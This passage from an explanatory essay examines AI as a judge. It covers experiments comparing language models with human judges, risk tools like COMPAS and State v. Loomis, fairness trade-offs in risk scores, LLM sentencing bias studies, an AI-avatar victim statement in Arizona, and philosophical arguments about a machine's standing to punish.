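The judges affirmed 93% of Vuković's convictions but only 56% of Horvat's. GPT-4o's affirmance rates for the two men showed no statistically significant difference. Precedent did influence GPT-4o, whose affirmance rate fell from 98% to 76% when the precedent supported reversal. The students' rate fell similarly, from 92% to 60%.

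GPT-4o can fairly be called a formalist in terms of what influenced its decisions, but it still affirmed about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent gave it reason to reverse. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The human judges affirmed Horvat's conviction twice as often when precedent supported him as when it went against him, which neither formalism nor realism predicts. This may be chance, since only about eight judges decided each version, and the other figures for judges call for the same caution.

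GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of the explanations it gave for its decisions, compared with 61% for the judges, and never mentioned policy. Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy, so the judges' explanations did not reveal its influence. Three judges reached a decision that contradicted their own reasoning. GPT-4o never did this, but when Posner and Saran repeated all 100 of its runs with the same settings, 24 produced a different decision. The overall pattern stayed the same, but a defendant's conviction could depend on which run the court used.

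They then tried 14 other combinations of model and setting, and 12 came closer to the students than to the judges. Only GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still differed from them by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges by about 60, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that followed precedent every time. A few models, including Llama 4 Scout, did respond to sympathy, but one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on the sympathetic defendant.

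### Trying to make the model judge like a judge

Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide like the human judges, which suggests that it had not merely misunderstood its role. Posner and Saran first asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so it missed the effects of both sympathy and precedent. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant.

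They also gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about trapped cavers who ate a companion. GPT-4o could apply those philosophies to the war-crimes case and predicted that the five judges would disagree again. But when it decided Horvat's appeal itself, using each philosophy in turn, it affirmed every time. Even when it was supposed to reason as a realist, it used policy arguments to explain why the existing law was good.

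Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected the model's decisions only when it was instructed to evaluate the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran report that the model was then more likely to approve the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the reverse of what the judges did. They nevertheless present this result as a step towards human judging.

They suggest that language models have absorbed the official account of judging, in which judges apply rules and have little discretion. Judicial opinions would reinforce that account because judges leave their other motives out of them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out the possibility that developers trained the models to respect the law instead.

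### The car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Critics pointed out that a war-crimes appeal is an unusual case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, therefore used a car-accident dispute that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. A passenger has suffered severe injuries, with damages of $750,000 for pain and similar losses. Kansas law, as the materials describe it, limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law has no limit. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

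Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota courts follow a standard, which leaves more to judgement, and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties had lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

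In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 92%, GPT-4o with 90%, o4-mini with 79% and Llama 4 Maverick with 75%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and there is little reason to expect them to do worse on this task. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any model.

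Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties had lived. Testing it only on South Dakota cases would have made it look perfectly formalist.

The judges' mistakes had a pattern, even though their 52% score looks like guessing. Kansas law was correct in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges disliked limiting the compensation of a badly injured woman. South Dakota's standard may have allowed them to avoid the limit, since its wording and the cases on it permit exceptions. If so, some of the "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks from the headline figures.

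Discretion cannot explain every result, however, because Wyoming's rule gives judges none. Under that rule, when the accident was in Kansas, only about a third of the judges applied the Kansas limit if the passenger was sympathetic, while all of them did if the driver was. Each group had only a handful of judges, so the difference may not mean much. The judges also had just 50 minutes, and some may have confused the two states.

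### Whether formalism makes a better judge

The models followed the law more often, but *Judge AI* does not conclude that they are better judges. Its main argument is that GPT-4o decided like the students. If formalism made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, the students would be better judges too, which Posner and Saran consider implausible. This argument seems too quick, because the experiment tested only how participants applied one precedent to a written record. Students may well be better at that and worse at the rest of a judge's work, such as managing a trial or noticing when a rule doesn't fit the facts.

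The realist argument is stronger. Legislatures cannot foresee every case, so judges who depart from a rule may prevent results that almost nobody would defend. The history of the Kansas limit gives this some support. In 2019, after the experiment with the judges, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit that some of them had avoided, holding that it violated the right to a jury trial.

But the Kansas court acted openly and gave constitutional reasons that others could criticise. A trial judge who quietly chooses Nebraska law because Kansas law seems unfair gives no such reasons, and the next injured passenger may get a judge who feels differently. People who worry about judges making law have good reason to prefer GPT-5 here. An AI judge that copied human judges completely would also have to hide the influence of sympathy, deciding on one ground and writing down another. Posner and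 Saran observe that it is hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

They leave the question open because the answer depends on what judges are for, and neither group can be marked against an independent list of correct decisions. They tentatively suggest limiting AI judges to minor disputes that clear rules can settle, with human judges reviewing the results.

The coach case would not qualify, because the test for recklessness is a standard rather than a rule. Whether the manager was reckless depends on whether the risk to the client was "substantial and unjustifiable". Even with that definition, an AI judge would still have to decide how much danger a fitness company may tolerate while it looks into two complaints.

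## How a machine would set a sentence

Suppose an AI judge has convicted the manager in the invented coach case of recklessly causing the client's injury, and now has to choose a punishment. The court in *Mercy* never faces this task, because everyone it convicts dies. An ordinary criminal court chooses from a range that may run from a fine to the longest prison term the statute allows. The facts of the crime alone do not determine the sentence within that range.

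### What the sentence is for

A court can punish offenders because they deserve it, to deter them and others, to protect the public, or to reform them. England's Sentencing Act 2020 requires judges to consider all of these aims, as well as reparation, but doesn't rank them. A human judge can work with an unranked list, but a program can compute a sentence only if it has a single quantity to maximise or a rule for trading one aim against another.

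More invented details show how much the sentence depends on the choice. The maximum is a year in prison. The manager is 45, has no criminal record, lost the job after the client went into hospital, and now sells furniture. A court that cares only about desert looks at what the manager did. The injury was serious, and the manager had read two complaints describing the danger. This is a bad case compared with other reckless injuries, and six months in prison would be defensible. The new job is irrelevant because it doesn't make the old conduct less blameworthy.

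A court that cares only about protecting the public looks at what the manager will probably do next. People don't go to a furniture seller for medical advice, so six months in prison would protect hardly anyone. The sensible sentence is a ban on running health services for some years, with no prison. The other court agrees on every fact and on the verdict but sends the manager to prison.

Deterrence would produce a third answer. Suppose switching the avatar off for repairs would have cost $40,000, and a manager who leaves a dangerous avatar running has a 5% chance of being convicted. A fine of F deters a purely calculating manager only if 0.05 × F is more than $40,000, so F must exceed $800,000. This answer is odd because most of the fine comes from the low chance of conviction, for which this manager is not to blame.

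The same fact can also support a lighter sentence under one aim and a heavier one under another. A 19-year-old manager might deserve a lighter sentence than a 45-year-old because he is less mature. But young people reoffend more often, so a court concerned with public protection would count youth against the offender. A programmer told only that age is "relevant" does not know whether it should shorten or lengthen the sentence.

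The criminologist Norval Morris proposed a compromise that sets upper and lower limits based on what the offender deserves, then uses the other aims of punishment to determine the sentence between them. If the manager deserved between three and nine months, the low risk of reoffending would bring the sentence down to three. A prediction of reoffending can therefore help determine the sentence within the limits, but somebody still has to set those limits, which data about reoffending cannot determine.

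### From a questionnaire to a risk score

The software that American courts consult mostly serves public protection. It produces a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to offend again or miss a court date. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to the Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary On John Tasioulas* (2024), COMPAS uses answers to a 137-item questionnaire.

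A machine would start with recorded facts about a person, such as age, previous convictions, pending charges and employment, then give each fact a weight and combine them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools, reports that most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, so "AI" is a loose term for them. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. The company behind COMPAS discloses little about its model, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. The review identified only one working system based on advanced machine learning, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. More powerful methods may add little, because they work best with rich material such as text or video, and a risk tool has only a handful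 of facts about each person.

The tool then turns the result into a category. COMPAS ranks people from 1 to 10 against a reference group, so an 8 means that someone scored higher than about 70% of that group. A hurried judge could easily misread it as an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 8 or more count as high risk. Where to draw the line is a policy decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as a positive prediction or a high risk. A lower threshold flags more people who would not reoffend but misses fewer who would. The threshold for a guilty verdict involved the same trade-off.

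The judge then receives the risk category with the rest of the file. The manager in the coach case, at 45 and with no record, would almost certainly be rated low risk. But these tools usually predict a new arrest or conviction for any offence, including shoplifting. A court trying to protect the public from this manager would want to know how likely the manager is to ignore another safety complaint, and no tool has the data to estimate that.

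### *State v. Loomis* and its limits

The leading American decision on these scores is now ten years old. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not inspect the secret formula, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

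The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, for example when deciding whether a low-risk offender could safely avoid prison or what conditions to attach to probation. It barred them from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that scores rest on group data, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

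These limits are hard to apply. Letting a low-risk offender avoid prison is a decision about whether to imprison someone, so the permitted use overlaps with the forbidden one. The requirement of independent reasons is easy to satisfy, because a judge influenced by a score can nearly always find something else in the file that supports the same sentence, and an appeal court sees only the judge's written reasons.

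The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so there is no national ruling on the question. In 2018 Congress extended the use of risk scores through the First Step Act, which requires one for federal prisoners and makes it a factor in how early some of them can leave. Criticism of COMPAS has continued, and the Australian Academy of Law mentions claims that it is biased against certain groups and that it more often leads to jailing someone who would not have reoffended than to releasing someone who does.

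### How well the scores predict

The simplest measure, the share of predictions that are correct, can be misleading. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested reoffend, a useless tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

Researchers usually report a risk tool's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means the tool scores every reoffender above everyone who did not reoffend. The AUC doesn't depend on which scores count as "high risk".

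Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results. Studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used at sentencing, values ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. Studies with more than 500 people ranged only from 0.57 to 0.75, so some of the extreme results probably came from small samples. An older analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

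A tool with an AUC of 0.70 puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to help an official who supervises 1,000 people and can visit only 200 of them, but it is much weaker support for adding a year to one person's sentence. A tool can also have a good AUC and still give inaccurate probabilities, because doubling everyone's estimated risk would not change the ranking. Checking the probabilities requires a calibration test, which very few validation studies report.

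Reoffending is also hard to measure. Most studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but police miss some crimes and patrol some streets more than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which do not depend on police resources. This is reassuring for bail decisions, but whether someone will appear in court rarely matters at sentencing.

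### Whether the scores beat judges

The best-known comparison of judges with a machine favors the machine. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail cases and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and detain low-risk people accused of serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

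Such a comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. The lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those people's behaviour gives evidence about the defendants who were jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to simulate several possibilities.

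Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), however, found that the PSA's recommendations produced more false alarms than judges working alone, so following them would have meant cash bail for more people who didn't need it. The success of Kleinberg's model is poor evidence for the PSA, because Kleinberg's was a purpose-built machine-learning model, while the PSA is the kind of simple points system that courts actually use.

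Neither result carries over easily to sentencing. The bail judges in Kleinberg's data were allowed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a researcher could reasonably call the release of a high-risk defendant a mistake. A sentencing judge may know that an offender is low risk and still choose prison because the crime was grave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem. If the judge in the coach case gave the low-risk manager six months because the crime deserved it, a researcher who looked only at reoffending would wrongly record an error.

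### What judges do with the advice

How much a machine's predictions help or harm depends on how often the judge follows them. In Mark Stasenko's story *The 28th*, the presiding judge signs whatever the machine recommends, but real judges have not done this so far.

The strongest evidence is a randomised trial of the PSA with 1,891 cases, in which some judges' files contained the tool's recommendation and others did not. Judges who received the recommendation acted in line with it 70% of the time, but they would often have made the same decision without it. Rates of wrongful detention and wrongful release did not differ significantly between the two groups, and this held across sex and race. An analysis of 22 observational studies found reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools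 have had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommended low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) estimated that following it systematically would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, while slightly increasing reoffending. But judges often overrode it, and its influence declined over the years. They were more lenient than the tool recommended towards some offenders, depending on age, marital status and employment, and harsher towards Black offenders.

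The last finding is a reason not to treat a human override as a safeguard in itself. But overrides can also be wise. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. The judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. To benefit from overrides, a court would have to record them and find out which judges' departures improve on the algorithm's advice.

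### Two kinds of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants in a Florida county as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

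In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group as high risk, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 200 | 80 |
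| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 300 | 720 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who are flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag therefore means the same thing in both groups. Yet someone in the first group who is never going to reoffend has a 40% chance of a flag, and a similar person in the second has a 10% chance. This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

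c × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool flags no reoffenders or makes no false alarms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call having an equal v across groups "predictive parity" and having both error rates equal across groups "equalized odds". They note that no tool can normally meet both conditions when the groups reoffend at different rates.

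Lowering the first group's false alarm rate to 10% would make the two groups' rates equal. But if a flag must still mean a 60% chance of reoffending, the tool could then flag only 125 people in that group. It would catch 75 of the 500 reoffenders and miss 425, up from 200. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would also equalize the rates, but it would wrongly flag another 240 people and help nobody.

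So a court that uses risk scores in sentencing cannot answer a complaint about unequal false alarms just by showing that the scores are equally reliable for everyone. If a flag adds a year in prison, 280 people serve an extra year for crimes they were not going to commit, and 200 of them come from the first group. The court has to decide whether that is acceptable as a matter of justice, not statistics. The answer also depends on what a flag does. Virginia used the prediction to keep some people out of prison, so the unequal errors would mean that fewer of the first group's harmless members were spared. Where a flag only brings an offer of drug treatment, the same errors do much less harm.

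The calculation also doesn't show that the tool uses group membership, or that its designers were prejudiced. It doesn't show that judges would be fairer without the tool, because the same arithmetic applies to a judge who predicts reoffending with the same c and v, though there is no table of the judge's predictions. It also doesn't show that 50% and 20% are the real reoffending rates. If half of each group reoffended but police caught only two in five of the second group's reoffenders, the records would show exactly these rates, and some of the second group's 720 apparent successes would be people who reoffended without being caught.

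A sentence based on desert alone avoids the problem because it uses no prediction. The manager's six months would not depend on what other managers do. But desert has its own problems with group differences, since the seriousness of an offence and the length of a criminal record also reflect where the police look and what prosecutors charge.

### Learning from past sentences

A machine can also predict what a judge would do instead of predicting crime. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing such a tool in February 2020, first for drug possession and later for rape. It compares the facts of a case with earlier cases and recommends a sentence, but the judge decides. In one of the first cases, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu reportedly sentenced Denis Modili to 12 months for drug possession after the tool had recommended 10.

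This method inherits whatever mixture of aims the earlier judges had, although it appears to avoid choosing among them. If those judges gave little weight to deterrence, the recommendation will too, and a magistrate who thinks deterrence matters more has a good reason to depart from it. The departure in Modili's case was small, which may mean that the tool was nearly right or that its number had influenced the magistrate. Numbers influenced sentences in an experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave nearly eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three.

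Large language models have been trained on many more criminal sentences than the Malaysian tool. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested how fairly the models use them. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 characteristics that should make no difference to the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. These characteristics have 161 possible values in total, so rewriting each judgment once for each value produced 177,100 versions of the facts. The team left out combinations where a characteristic could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

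Sixteen models then passed sentence. Hu and colleagues first measured inconsistency, the share of judgments in which changing an irrelevant characteristic changed the sentence. They then measured bias by testing whether the changes went systematically in one direction, for example towards longer sentences for men. Finally, they measured "imbalanced inaccuracy", which is whether a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. A model can be biased but equally inaccurate for two groups, for example if it gave one group 100 months and the other 200 when both really received 150.

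For the main test, the team set the models to be as predictable as possible, which left 15 models to compare. On average, an irrelevant change altered the sentence in more than 15% of judgments (the paper also gives the figure as around 18%). Fourteen models showed significant bias, and 14 showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy. The defendant's wealth affected sentences in far more models than the victim's age did. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally received shorter sentences, and when household registration did, people registered in rural areas received longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

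The models' sentences missed the real ones by an average of 65 months, or more than five years. The average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so some of the models' sentences must have been far too long. If a defendant really received one year and the model gave three, the error would be 200%, close to the average.

More accurate models also tended to be more biased. This makes sense if accuracy means closeness to human judges' sentences, since a model that copies those sentences well will also copy the judges' prejudices. It is also a reason to doubt whether the real sentences are the right standard. Measured bias was lower when randomness was higher, but this doesn't help defendants if the randomness only hides the bias.

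Some of these results need caution because language models can give different answers to an identical question, so part of the inconsistency may have had nothing to do with the altered characteristic. The count of significant biases also doesn't measure how many months each one added to or removed from a sentence. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, and current models are much stronger. But newer models in the study were no less biased than older ones, and the one DeepSeek reasoning model the team tried was not clearly fairer. Wu's experiment with simulated jurors also found bias in more recent models.

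These findings seem to conflict with *Judge AI*, in which a defendant's sympathetic character hardly affected GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had a precedent to follow there. No precedent determines whether a sentence should be 30 months or 36, so irrelevant facts can affect sentencing much more.

### Proving that a sentence was biased

A defendant who suspects bias has to prove it, which is difficult under American law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required evidence of purposeful discrimination in the defendant's own case, so statistics about a whole system were not enough. California departed from this rule in its Racial Justice Act of 2020. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, explains that defendants there can challenge a sentence by showing that courts in the same county punished similar people of another race less severely. Yet a state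 committee found only three cases in which a trial court had reached the merits of such a statistical claim, and two of them failed because the court rejected the expert's methods.

Komarla has built a free platform that searches 95,000 Californian prison records for similar cases and tests for a disparity. GPT-5-mini writes up the results, but conventional software does the calculations because general-purpose models had reached only 58% accuracy on a benchmark of statistical reasoning. Human evaluators gave the model an average score of 0.80 out of 1 for explaining margins of error and 0.61 for explaining the limits of small samples. The lower score matters in court because the prosecution can easily rebut a lawyer who overlooks a small sample.

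An AI judge would be easier to test for racial bias than a human one. A defendant could have it sentence the same case again with only the race changed, and repeat this a thousand times to separate bias from chance. Nobody can do that with a human judge, who remembers the first hearing. The test would miss bias that works through related facts, such as the defendant's neighbourhood or school. It would also require access to the system, which Loomis failed to get for COMPAS.

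### The mock sentencing in Sydney

On 13 October 2025 the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers staged an AI sentencing at the SXSW Sydney festival. *Could AI one day replace a human judge?* (Robbie, 2025) describes the case, which was set in 2035 and involved a software engineer accused of embezzling $500,000 from her employer. The AI judge sentenced her using digital evidence, risk algorithms and "sentiment analysis", software that classifies the emotion in someone's words. A judge, an ethicist and a lawyer then discussed the decision.

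Published accounts report the discussion but not the length of the sentence. Of the inputs listed, a risk algorithm serves public protection. Sentiment analysis could test for remorse, which a court might count towards desert or reform, but it would reward defendants who have learned to phrase an apology well. None of the inputs determines how long a prison term $500,000 warrants.

According to Ma, Judge Ellen Skinner, speaking for herself, thought AI could be useful for giving judges better evidence about risk. She wanted courts to be open about the facts they put into it. The ethicist Peter Collins argued that AI is "not necessarily swayed by bias" as humans are, though he also warned that people had falsified crime statistics. That warning undermines his argument, because a model trained on false statistics will reproduce them even if it has no bias of its own. The lawyer Matt McMillan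 suggested that someone appealing an AI's sentence might ask for a review of the code as well as a new hearing.

By the end, a clear majority of the audience favoured a system in which humans and AI work together. This was the most comfortable of the three options, but it does not settle who decides when the two disagree. In the PSA trial, human judges made the final decisions, and the machine's advice made no measurable difference to their mistakes.

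### The dead victim who addressed the court

AI served as the voice of a victim at a sentencing hearing in Arizona. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in 2021. The Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) records that a jury convicted him of reckless manslaughter, which requires the same state of mind as the charge against the manager in the coach case.

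At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgave Horcasitas and said that in another life the two men could have been friends. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that AI produced the likeness but Wales wrote every word. The avatar was therefore closer to a puppet than to the coach's copy, which composes its own advice. Ten people also spoke in support of Pelkey at the hearing, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*.

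Judge Todd Lang praised the video and said it felt "genuine". He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum. The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that this was a year more than the prosecutors had asked for. The family had requested the maximum, and Newsday quotes Lang telling them, "even though that's what you wanted, you allowed Chris to speak from his heart".

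It is hard to say which aim of sentencing the video could have served. A victim's forgiveness might support a shorter sentence, if it counts at all. A likeable victim might make the loss seem greater, and so the crime more serious, although killing an unpleasant man is just as wrong. The video was irrelevant to deterrence and to whether Horcasitas was dangerous.

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, did not object to the video at the hearing. In Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, he said he had thought it "cringe" and now believed it had lengthened the sentence. Horcasitas appealed. The state and the victims answered that the video clearly identified Wales as its author and was no different from other videos shown at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

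The appeal court disagreed. In a decision released on 30 September 2026, it left the conviction in place but threw out the sentence because the video was unreliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The court compared the case with *State v. Rose*, in which the judge sentencing a police officer's murderer had seen photographs of the officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what was fair, and the court held that the video exceeded it because it "does not reflect actual events". The court cited Lang's praise as evidence that the video had influenced him, and found the procedure "fundamentally unfair".

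Wales told Gault that she had wanted to move the judge, as any victim's family does. She also pointed out that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Her better argument is that she may lawfully read the same script aloud at the new hearing, and plans to. If the words are acceptable, the court must be objecting to the face and voice. That objection seems sound, because everyone can hear that a grieving sister is imagining her brother's forgiveness when Wales reads the script, but it is easy to take the same words from Pelkey's likeness as evidence of what he would have felt, which nobody knows.

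The appeal court could only infer the video's effect from what Lang said about it. With an AI judge, the court could have ordered a second run without the video and compared the sentences. Unless a higher court intervenes, Lang will conduct the second hearing. If he again gives ten and a half years, it could mean either that the video had no effect the first time or that his memory of it still influences him.

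## Whether a machine has the standing to punish

A stranger who takes away a child's phone for bullying may be right that the child bullied someone and deserves to lose the phone, but it is not the stranger's place to punish the child. Philosophers say that the stranger lacks standing. (In court procedure, "standing" means the right to bring a case.) Suppose that an AI judge sends the manager in the invented coach case to prison for six months, and that its verdicts and sentences are as accurate as a good human judge's. The manager then has no more reason to suspect a mistake than if a good human judge had decided the case. The remaining complaint would be that a machine lacks the standing to sentence anyone.

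### Why a state might want an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly won opinion-writing competitions against human judges and was well protected against hacking. He would assess the software by its written opinions, even though no human judgement lay behind them. Lawyers already rely on what human judges write, because nobody can inspect a judge's mind.

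Persuasiveness is an imperfect test, however. A capable model could probably write one convincing opinion that convicts the manager and another that acquits. A careful opinion also takes a human judge days to write, so it is some evidence that the judge worked through the file, but a model can write one in seconds. These doubts matter less if the AI judge is already known to be accurate. Volokh's argument then becomes that only a judge's accuracy should count, which opponents of machine punishment reject.

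Equal treatment is a more practical argument for AI judges. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former British justice secretary, cites research on American asylum cases in which one judge accepted 5% of Colombian applicants and another accepted 88%. He also mentions a study that found judges more lenient after a meal, though critics have objected that the cases did not come up in random order. With a single AI judge, the outcome would not depend on who heard the case, provided the AI gave the same answer each time. GPT-4o did not always do so in the war-crimes appeal.

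But if the same AI judge decides every case, its mistakes can affect all of them. Buckland gives the hypothetical example of a system that learns past judges' prejudice against asylum seekers from Chad. Its rejections could then become training data for later versions. Under the old lottery, some of these applicants would have drawn a better judge.

Delay and cost may be the strongest arguments for AI judges. The Crown Courts of England and Wales, which try serious crimes, ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases. Some defendants who may be acquitted wait in jail for trial, while witnesses forget what they saw. Many people also cannot afford a lawyer. For them, the alternative to an AI judge may be a hearing in which they cannot argue their case effectively, or no hearing at all. Machines could help without deciding every case. Buckland suggests that a trained clerk or an algorithm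 could handle thousands of formulaic matters, such as simple traffic offences, which would leave judges more time for the rest.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, adds an argument from predictability aimed at textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written. Kieffaber imagines a country, founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also ask Judge.AI for an opinion before they act. The manager could have asked whether leaving the avatar running for another week would be a crime, a question that most criminal courts refuse to answer in advance. This would be fairer, since it is hard to justify punishing people who could not have known they were breaking the law. Yet someone determined to take risks could use the service to find out how much danger the court would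 tolerate. The words of a statute also do not always settle the answer, for example when a court must decide whether a risk is "unjustifiable".

### Punishment as blame

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other harsh treatment because it expresses condemnation. A quarantined patient may lose as much freedom as a prisoner, but nobody blames the patient. Antony Duff later developed a theory of punishment as communication, in which a political community calls one of its members to account and hopes the offender will come to recognise the wrong. If this is right, a machine can lock the manager up but cannot punish, because it does not belong to the community and has no values of its own that the manager has offended.

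In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti makes a related argument about juries. Jurors worry about hurting an innocent person and imagine being the defendant. They also have to decide whether their doubt means they should deliberate longer or that the evidence is too weak. Chakravarti argues that an AI system registers only how much uncertainty there is. A jury's verdict also "symbolizes willingness to bear accountability for imposing a punishment", and software cannot bear that accountability.

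The best reply is that the community, not the judge personally, condemns the manager. If the judge retires the next day, the manager is still convicted. An elected legislature made reckless injury a crime, and a machine could deliver the legislature's message much as a printed letter delivers its sender's.

This reply is only partly right, because the legislature condemned reckless injury in general. It never considered whether this manager, who read two complaints and may have thought an engineer was dealing with them, deserves condemnation. If no human considers that, it is hard to say who has blamed the manager. A human judge could solve this problem by examining the machine's decision and adopting it, but a judge who signs it without reading it would add nothing.

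Chakravarti's argument works only if the weight of responsibility jurors feel matters in itself, perhaps because people about to lose their freedom are owed a decision that somebody found hard to make. If it matters only because it makes jurors careful, an equally accurate machine provides the same benefit. Buckland, who sat as a part-time judge, recalls that the responsibility could weigh "extremely heavily". But legal systems also protect jurors from that weight. Chakravarti draws on the historian James Whitman, who traces the reasonable-doubt rule to medieval Christians' fear of passing judgement, which they thought belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict comforted jurors by letting twelve people share the responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves".

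### A judge who could be the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) object to AI judges because, unlike human jurors, they will never be defendants. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be exposed to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. Citizens then convict one another as equals. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their argument does not rely on humans being better at spotting errors, because they expect that advantage to disappear.

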